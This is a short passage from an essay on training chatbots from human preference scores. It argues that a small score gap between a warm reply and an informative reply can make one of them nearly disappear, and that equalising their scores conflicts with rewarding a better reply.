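But this defence of arbitrary picking doesn't apply to a chatbot that always picks the same kind of reply. A coin toss would give some users the warm reply and others the informative one, whereas training on a small score gap can make one of them almost disappear. Developers could get closer to a coin toss by giving A and B the same score and starting from a model that produces both equally often. But they can't also give the improved reply A+ that score without losing annotators' clear preference for A+ over A.
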